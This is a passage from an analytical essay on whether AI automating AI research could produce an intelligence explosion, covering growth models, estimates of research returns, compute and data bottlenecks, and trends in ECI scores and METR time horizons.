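So far the stock of chips has been fixed. If revenue can pay for more chips and data, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive has three terms:

1. the research loop itself, adjusted for the growing difficulty of research;
2. the loop in which capability brings in money that pays for training compute and data;
3. the loop in which the money pays for experiments and for running more AI researchers.

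Acceleration sustains itself if the three terms add up to more than 1. With made-up values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, no loop could sustain acceleration alone, but the terms add up to 1.1. So the software-only loop can be too weak for an intelligence explosion while the combined system is strong enough for one.

The money can come from a whole country's output or one company's revenue. The loop through one company's revenue is already running, but AI companies currently get much of their money from investors who expect future revenue. Those expectations can change much faster than the models do. The economic terms also require five more elasticities, including how much output rises when AI becomes more capable, for which there is little direct evidence.

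Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed the general theory behind this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, many sectors do research, and progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers develop software. The model represents these effects in a table of elasticities, with an entry for each sector's effect on every sector, including itself. Growth is explosive if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number calculated from its entries, is greater than 1.

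For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.8% and the rate of chip progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of chip progress by 0.8% and the rate of software progress by 0.3%. Each sector alone has an elasticity of 0.8, so its growth slows. But if both improve by 1%, each one's rate of progress rises by 1.1% (0.8% + 0.3%). The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, and because it is above 1, growth in both sectors accelerates.

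Davidson and colleagues find that automating research can offset diminishing returns through links between sectors and through the extra output that finances more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, in the strict sense of reaching infinity in finite time, within six years. They also report that bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances quickly enough.

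The six-year figure is not a forecast, because a simple simulation that reaches infinity has left something out. The more important result is how little automation the other sectors needed. A sceptic who shows that r is below 1 for software rules out one route to explosive growth, but would still need a separate argument against the linked system.

### How long each round takes

All these equations treat progress as continuous, so even the smallest gain in efficiency helps with research immediately. In practice, gains arrive in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

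His result that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth follows from a more general theorem, which gives two conditions for capability to reach infinity in finite time. Generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those generations must sum to infinity. Generation times that halve each time, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, meet the first condition. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit.

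Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, capability stays finite at any given time, even if each round multiplies it by a huge and rising factor. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly faster, capability becomes infinite in finite time, even if the nth round adds just 1/n to it.

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. But if a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it grows faster than any exponential while remaining finite on every date. Ord thinks that if the feedback loop produces faster-than-exponential growth at all, it is likely to be of this kind.

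A minimum time per round may make little difference in the years that people care about most. In the example with r at 1.3, ten doublings took 28 months. If each doubling is one round and no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings take as long as before and the last six take three months each, for a total of 36 months. The minimum prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it delays a thousandfold gain by only eight months.

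Ord describes a plausible sequence in which progress is at first exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much faster pace set by machines. Finally, progress levels off as the technology approaches some limit. That limit may be far below the best possible intelligence, because it could come from the chips, the kind of algorithm or the training data.

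Ord also gives reasons to rely less on forecasts based on r. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, including at capability levels nobody has reached. A measured elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. Near the threshold, very small differences also change the outcome, and the available measurements are rough. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for training runs. This seems worthwhile, because a company can time a training run far more accurately than anyone can estimate r.

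The shape of capability growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on another if the second is the logarithm of the first. Some measures could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An infinite METR time horizon, for example, would only mean that a model did the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. The model could still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work.

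### More copies or better ones

In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because L adds them up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

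The tasks are complements, so research needs all of them. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster and the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli derives a limit on the resulting gain. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most 1 ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. This limit rises far more when AI takes over the last tasks than when it takes over the first. With his central value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do nine tenths.

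If only capability improves, the company can hand more tasks to AI, but it has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them. Output cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI effort, which stops growing when efficiency stops improving. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs progress in both capability and efficiency to outpace the growing difficulty of research, and the slower of the two limits the speed. Tadepalli defines a separate r for each, and both must be above 1.

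He then estimates them from data. Efficiency has been growing roughly 2.5 times a year (0.92 in natural-log units) and research staff about 2.4 times (0.86). Dividing the first log rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. He fits a curve to the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks, and on this curve each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

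Tadepalli also ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. He stresses that this is only the share of runs with inputs chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The return on efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

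Separating the two conditions is an improvement, but the 80% figure overstates the support for the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck. That finding depends on the capability estimate, and the steps behind the estimate are weak. Succeeding at a task half the time is not the same as being able to take it over, and METR's tasks are much better specified than much of AI research. Horizons have recently doubled about every 131 days, so on the fitted curve about 92% of the remaining human-only work would disappear every year, which seems far too fast for research as a whole. If capability returns are much lower, capability could be the bottleneck instead.

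Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, because some share of tasks always remains for people. It suits the period before AI can do everything a researcher does, while the simple equation with L = C × A suits the period afterwards. The model also omits an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because it would count AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at a task it could already do.

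### What the equations leave out

The most serious omission from the simple model is experimental compute. Suppose research effort is proportional to labour to the power 1/3 times experimental compute to the power 2/3. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce then raises effort by only 26%, and r falls to a third of its former value, for example from 1.3 to 0.43. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make this adjustment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which lowers their estimate of returns from above 1 to below 1.

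Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency let a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, experimental compute would in effect grow along with the AI workforce, and r would return to 1.3. This may happen if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but it may not if an idea has to be tested at nearly the size of the latest model, since that size would stay the same however efficient the algorithms became. The reply also applies to training time, because a more efficient algorithm can shorten the training run, though probably not without limit.

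The simple model also uses A for both the efficiency of training, which determines how much compute it takes to create a model of a given ability, and the efficiency of running that model, which determines how many copies the company can use. A discovery can improve one without the other. Cunningham and colleagues sketch a version that separates them and find that the two can reinforce each other, so that the combined loop accelerates even if training research alone would not.

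The simple equation also treats efficiency gains as adding more equally able researchers, not as making them more intelligent, so Ord says it really describes a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and he points out that there is still no actual model of an intelligence explosion.

New algorithms may also need growing amounts of compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has been much greater for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of their model, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A (the level of algorithmic progress) and training compute. Once A exceeds training compute, even a perfect automated researcher can't raise capability without more compute.

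But past progress may have favoured large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger and had little reason to look for anything else. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have found methods suited to that limit, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. If so, AI working under the same limit could find them too.

The equations also apply Jones's model far outside the conditions it was written for. He wrote it for whole economies, in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and the new researchers would be unlike any whose work produced the historical record. Even a perfectly measured r would describe how human researchers improved algorithms with growing budgets, whereas the forecast requires r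 for AI researchers with a fixed budget.

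## Historical data on research returns and bottlenecks

So far, researchers can estimate r only from the record of human research, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. These growth rates are logarithmic, so something that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort also triples, r is 1.

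Research effort combines people and chips, and Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of spending. If a company gets the most research for its money, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research, and an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. Suppose salaries take a third of the budget and staff grows 2.5-fold a year, while experimental compute takes the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Effort then grows at a log rate of ⅓ × 0.92 + ⅔ × 1.19, or 1.10 a year, which means it triples annually. These numbers are close to those Cunningham and colleagues cite for leading AI companies, though outsiders don't know the real budget shares.

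Ho and Whitfill did a similar calculation for OpenAI. They put annual growth at 3.7-fold for compute, 2.3-fold for staff and 3-fold for efficiency, and gave compute two thirds of the weight, which makes r about 0.96. When they measured effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though the ranges were very wide. The choice of effort measure is therefore enough to move r from below 1 to above it.

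### Ideas get harder to find, but how much harder?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. The returns to research were still high, although people often cite this finding against an intelligence explosion. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those decades, while an 18-fold rise in research effort is only about four doublings, so r for chips was about 5.

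The confusion comes from mixing up r with the elasticity 1 − β in the Jones equation. This elasticity is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology raises the rate of further improvement if research effort stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They add that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), in a survey of methods for estimating how research produces ideas, and Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, found the same for software and AI algorithms. When the elasticity is below 1, a fixed research staff can't produce an explosion, but once better algorithms enlarge the staff, whether one occurs depends on r.

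Eth and Davidson conclude that r for AI software is probably above 1. They looked at how quickly efficiency had doubled in different fields:

- The compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.
- Rougher analyses of shorter periods gave 4 to 6 months for language translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota.
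- For language models, an Epoch AI analysis covering 2012 to 2023 gave about 8 months for training. The cost of running a language model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that.
- Among algorithms in general, close to half of the families showed basically no improvement on large problems over several decades.

Eth and Davidson put most weight on language models and settle on about six months. If research effort triples every year, that makes r about 1.26. But the Epoch AI estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which gives values of r from 1.5 down to 0.54. They also measure research effort by the number of human researchers. Leading companies' compute has been growing at least as fast as their staff, so leaving it out probably raises the estimate of r.

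### How fast are algorithms improving?

More recent estimates disagree even more. Those that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ partly in what they cover. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Others cover the entire stack, which includes later training and other techniques that make the model more useful. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that pretraining algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5 times for the entire stack, and Ho (2026) estimates 10 times. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that no single number describes progress in pretraining, because efficiency has risen by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models and only 1.5 at small scale.

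If research effort triples every year, each of these estimates implies a different r:

| Estimate | Covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Entire stack | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
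| Ho | Entire stack | 10 times | 2.10 |

The highest value of r in the table is nearly six times the lowest. Doubling research effort makes algorithms 29% more efficient if r is 0.37 and more than four times as efficient if r is 2.1.

Gundlach's finding is the most awkward for anyone who expects a software-only explosion. On a fixed stock of chips, a company can't keep moving to larger training runs, so the relevant r may be nearer the bottom of the range than the headline estimates suggest. (The small-scale figure may be too pessimistic, though, for the reason given in the previous section: companies had little need to look for methods suited to a fixed scale.)

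The data have other problems, and they don't all push the same way:

- Few companies publish the compute behind their models, so estimates since 2024 are uncertain. That is exactly the period in which AI began to do much of the coding.
- Staff counts include people who do no research.
- Ideas leak between fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature that language models borrowed from computer vision, which a count of language papers would miss. They also point out that academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If so, counting them would lower the growth of effort and raise r.
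- Efficiency comes as an average over years, so researchers have to assume steady progress. Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have marked an acceleration.

AI is also beginning to distort measurements of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research, but they quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this work made up only 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold. With efficiency still tripling each year, r would drop from 1 to about 0.73, a change that estimates from older data can't capture.

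### Can researchers do without compute?

Even a good estimate of r wouldn't be enough, because an AI company that automates research gets far more labour without getting more chips. Most compute in AI research goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The pace of progress would therefore depend heavily on how far extra labour can replace extra experiments.

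Economists describe this with the "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research:

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour, whether people or AI supply it. The weight γ (gamma) measures how important compute is. The formula raises each input to the power ρ (rho), takes a weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ. Whitfill and Wu write the formula in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ).

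- If ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), compute and labour are substitutes. Enough labour can raise research effort without limit, even with no new chips.
- If ρ is 0 (σ equal to 1), the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the case that the previous section used. More labour always helps, but by less and less.
- If ρ is below 0 (σ below 1), they are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on what any amount of labour can do.

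The ceiling is the value F approaches as L grows without limit and K stays at 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, so F approaches γ^(1/ρ). If γ is ½ and ρ is −0.2, this is 2⁵, or 32. Unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, assuming progress is proportional to research effort. The speed-up also grows slowly with labour. A hundred times as much labour gives a 6-fold speed-up, and a million times as much gives 24-fold.

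| ρ | σ | Ceiling if compute has half the weight | Ceiling if compute has two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024-fold | 58-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32-fold | 7.6-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |

A small change in ρ therefore makes a very large difference, and people who argue about whether compute "is a bottleneck" without giving a value for ρ may disagree very little.

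A fixed ceiling of 32 rules out a runaway but still allows a year of much faster progress. Suppose algorithms have been tripling in efficiency every year, β is 1, and automation delivers the full 32-fold increase in effort at once. Efficiency rises about 36-fold in the first year, which is more than three years of progress at the old pace. In the second year it only doubles, which is slower than before automation, because research has become much harder.

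Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute will slow progress, but they reply, as mentioned in the previous section, that better algorithms make experiments need less compute. The K in the formula then stands for the number of useful experiments, so the ceiling of 32 applies to a growing quantity. In the example above, progress would continue at 32 times the old pace instead of fading after the first year.

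Whitfill and Wu used data on AI companies to test whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements in research. They looked at how companies responded as the price of compute changed relative to the price of researchers. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff, and companies respond by using more than about 10% more of it per researcher, the two are substitutes; if the increase is smaller, they are complements. Whitfill and Wu found that compute and labour are substitutes in the version of their model that counts all research compute, but complements in the version that counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the latest models.

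A made-up example shows how the same facts can support both. Suppose that over some years compute becomes 10 times cheaper, wages stay the same, and compute per researcher rises 100-fold. Compute use has grown far more than in proportion to the fall in price, so σ is 2. Now suppose that the latest models also became 1,000 times larger. An experiment at the scale of the latest models then costs 100 times as much as before, and each researcher can run a tenth as many. The number of experiments has fallen far less than in proportion to the rise in price, so σ is 0.5.

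So the statistics turn on the same question as Eth and Davidson's reply, namely whether researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size. I.e. if small experiments are good enough, compute looks replaceable and the ceiling rises with progress. If they aren't, it looks irreplaceable and the ceiling stays put. The truth probably varies with the kind of idea. (METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic guesses that AI caused most of a recent acceleration that faster growth in training compute can't explain, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, though critics answer, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports, that the company's spending on compute has grown even faster.)

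### Data, judgement and crowds of agents

Data could run short as well as compute. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, some of the gains listed as algorithmic in the table above came from cleaner text and from training material that companies paid people to produce. AI researchers couldn't repeat those gains by thinking alone, and r for algorithms alone would be lower than estimated.

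Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why a shortage of training data might slow the loop in which AI improves AI. AI can already make its own training data where a computer can check the result. For example, it can produce many maths problems, keep the solutions that pass the check, and train the next model on them. It can also practise in simulated environments, which is how the game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. But most work has no automatic check or fast simulator, and AI still needs far more examples than a person does to learn something new. The article suggests that fixing this will probably take a new approach to training.

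Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues the opposite. Its author looked for strong bottlenecks, such as a possible need for millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The author doubts that any of them would stop progress from accelerating, but accepts that they would slow it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish pretraining data from the material used in later training. Filtering pretraining text seems to be a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design the later material, so its supply may be able to grow.

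The data objection seems stronger against rapid automation of all work than against a feedback loop inside an AI company. Much of AI research consists of code and measurable results, where AI-generated data works best, and AI companies already employ experts who could check the rest. A data shortage could therefore lead to the narrow acceleration described in the previous section.

Human judgement is another kind of limit. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) has studied research as a process with weak links, in which the tasks that AI does badly hold back the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues cite him for the point that each extra unit of AI labour is worth less as AI labour grows faster than human labour. For example, if only people can choose which experiments to run, and this takes a tenth of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous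 speeds up the project at most tenfold.

There is little agreement on which tasks are the weak links. The usual candidate is "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Among the studies Cunningham and colleagues cite, one found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found AI weak at both taste and execution. AI's taste could also improve like any other skill. The weak-link argument is much stronger on what happens while a link stays weak than on how long it will stay weak.

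The last of these limits concerns the number of AI researchers. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that models of an intelligence explosion assume far too large a gain from adding agents. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which means that researchers help one another more than they duplicate each other's work. Naam compares these assumptions with experiments in which many agents work together on a hard problem. In Naam's view, the clearest evidence from larger teams shows gains that are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same gain.

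This would stop the loop if it held for research in general. If every doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research, and every doubling of the workforce adds only a fixed amount of research, the workforce can't keep up. Even under milder diminishing returns, where output rises with the number of agents to the power 0.2, doubling output takes 32 times as many agents.

But the experiments measure whether a crowd can solve harder problems than an individual, while a lot of AI research consists of trying separate ideas. A company has hundreds of them, and a hundred agents can try a hundred at once. Naam agrees that more agents solve many problems faster, but thinks the difficulty lies in the conceptual breakthroughs that a self-sustaining loop may need. It's an open question whether the loop does need them. The argument does show that λ, the exponent for working in parallel,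 could be quite different for copies of one model than for people. We can't tell from the historical data, which only give the ratio λ/β. If λ for AI is half what it is for people and β is the same, r is also half as large.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine the estimates into a test that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The loop sustains itself if

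r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

They take r as 1 because efficiency and effort both triple each year. They get the last term by comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. A 2.7-fold increase in compute, which is one unit of log compute, goes with about 6.5 ECI points. They assume that better algorithms raise the score by as much as an equivalent increase in compute. One ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

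The intuition is that one more ECI point takes roughly a 15% improvement in algorithms. If r is 1, that improvement makes the next one about 15% harder to find, so the resulting model has to make research at least 15% more productive to keep progress from slowing. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

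Nobody has measured that effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, alongside the coding tool Claude Code, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If productivity rises fourfold over 16 points, each point adds about 9%.

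On these figures, the loop is a bit more than half as strong as it would need to be. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect has probably been rising. If the first 9 points raised productivity to 1.4 times its starting level and the last 7 raised it to 4 times that level, each of the last 7 points would have added about 15%, which is right at the threshold.

The threshold also depends on r. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, it rises to about 18%. If they improve 10-fold, it falls to about 7%, so even the average of 9% is enough. The conclusion that the loop falls short therefore depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress and on the assumption that research effort has tripled each year.

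Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model but gets a much more pessimistic result, in which the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The difference between the results must come from the inputs, most likely from how much AI has raised research productivity.

The 9% was a generous figure from the start. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate, and they only need it to show that the loop falls short even then. They also note that labour accounts for only part of research, so an uplift for people overstates the uplift for research as a whole. Suppose labour has a third of the weight and compute the rest, as in the earlier example. Research effort then rises by the cube root of the uplift, and a fourfold uplift becomes 1.6-fold. Naam may have reached the figure by another route, but this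 correction alone is enough to get there:

| Uplift for researchers over 16 ECI points | Shortfall if all of it counts | Shortfall if labour has a third of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 2 times | 3.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 1.4 times | 7-fold | 22-fold |

The lower two rows use the range of self-reported gains in a METR survey of technical workers. Naam cites evidence that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Using the 1.6-fold increase as a direct measure of research effort in the calculation again gives a shortfall of about 5.

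Naam's range seems to describe the recent past better, because an engineer feeling four times as productive is not the same as a fourfold rise in research. It is less useful as a forecast. If algorithms have been improving 10-fold a year, every shortfall in the table is about half as large. Both calculations also average over a period when AI went from barely helping to writing most of the code, so neither can be used to predict how much the next ECI point will add. They also leave out the feedback loops through money and chips.

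### Experiments that could settle the parameters

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They propose three kinds of experiment.

Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from data by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, holding everything else fixed. Existing studies infer progress from published papers, so they can't vary one factor at a time. If most of the gains came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely.

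To measure how much research depends on compute, a company or funder could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. If the groups with small budgets find nearly as many useful improvements, compute is less of a bottleneck than pessimists fear. The same researchers could then run scaling experiments, which test methods that work in small training runs in progressively larger ones. These experiments would bear directly on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

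As an easier first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. The answers would need to be very precise, though. If compute has two thirds of the weight, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 26% when ρ is 0 and by 20% when ρ is −1. Few managers could tell those apart, yet adding labour can speed up research without limit when ρ is 0, and by at most 1.5-fold when ρ is −1.

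A hundredfold increase in labour would be much more revealing because it would raise research effort 4.6-fold in the first case and still less than 1.5-fold in the second. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it can run a hundred times as many AI agents while keeping the compute for experiments fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. The result would not separate the value of extra labour from the weaknesses of current agents, but this matters less because the forecast is about agents.

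Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle every question. Testing whether a method works at the scale of the latest models requires a training run of that size, which only a handful of companies can afford.

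## Trends in benchmark scores

Until someone runs such experiments, outsiders can look for the loop's effects in models' public test scores. These scores have been rising for years, but if AI were making AI research much faster, they should be rising faster than they used to.

### How to detect a change of pace

Researchers can plot the score of each record-setting model against its release date. If the points lie on a straight line, progress is steady. To test for an acceleration, researchers can fit two lines that meet at some date and compare them with the single line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the fit has to improve by enough to justify the extra slope and the freedom to choose the date.

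Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one before a break date and one after it. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Of 5,000 possible break dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, favoured two lines over one by factors of 13.5 and 5.7 respectively.

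Seventeen data points aren't many, so Epoch AI also resampled the data at random and repeated the fit. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 11 points a year before the break and from 13 to 18 after it, with a speed-up of between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. The break could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. On BIC, the stricter criterion, a single line was still the better model in about a fifth of the resampled datasets. So progress probably accelerated, but the size and date of the change are uncertain.

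Progress might also have sped up smoothly, as it would under a strengthening feedback loop. Two straight lines would then be the wrong shape, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve can match past scores very well and still predict badly, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released before a cut-off date and measured its errors over the next six months, then repeated this with later cut-offs.

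On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests), the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, though, so these data can't rule out ongoing acceleration.

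### Do reasoning models explain it?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Around then, companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and to use more compute for each answer. If these changes caused the acceleration, scores should have started rising faster only where the new methods help.

That is roughly what happened. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which isn't what companies have been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to see. Progress looks much slower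 when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's time horizon under that condition at roughly three minutes, and estimates that the horizon of frontier models has doubled about once a year since 2019.

The timing fits less well, since the estimated break comes five months before o1-preview. This is partly due to the method, because two lines that have to meet can't reproduce a sudden jump, so the steeper line has to start early. But non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the record among them rose only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and then 10 points by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The early scores are uncertain by several points in each direction, so the real difference between the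 two periods may be smaller. Reasoning models probably explain most but not all of the acceleration.

AI did little AI research in 2024, so the clearest acceleration in the public record must have come mainly from something else. Before attributing another acceleration to AI doing AI research, an analyst would have to rule out a new training method as the cause.

### The public record since 2024

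The ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, in August 2025, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. The rate held steady even as AI coding tools went from marginally useful to writing most of the code at AI companies.

This is weaker evidence against an acceleration than it looks, because a recent acceleration would take months to show up. Suppose the pace had doubled to 28 points a year on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out. The record would still have stayed within Epoch AI's 90% prediction band, which is nearly 10 points wide by late 2026, until mid-November. In those roughly five months, the field would have made more than ten months of progress at the old rate.

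No public model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 by 1 September. Globaia's undated dashboard lists a later record of 174, but I put little weight on it because Globaia's scores may not be on the same scale as Epoch AI's. The dashboard gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in March 2023, while Epoch AI's September data give it 126. If the scales do match, 174 would be high but not a clear break from Epoch AI's trend, which predicts about 169 for mid-December, with a band from about 165 to 176.

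### How fast time horizons double

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. Its doubling times depend heavily on the starting year, and somewhat on the tasks:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
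| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The ranges are 95% intervals where METR gives them, and the 2019 figure for the new tasks uses the old results for the earliest models. Horizons have clearly grown faster in recent years, but the choice of tasks alone changed the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher estimates for new ones make the trend line steeper, even though the models hadn't changed.

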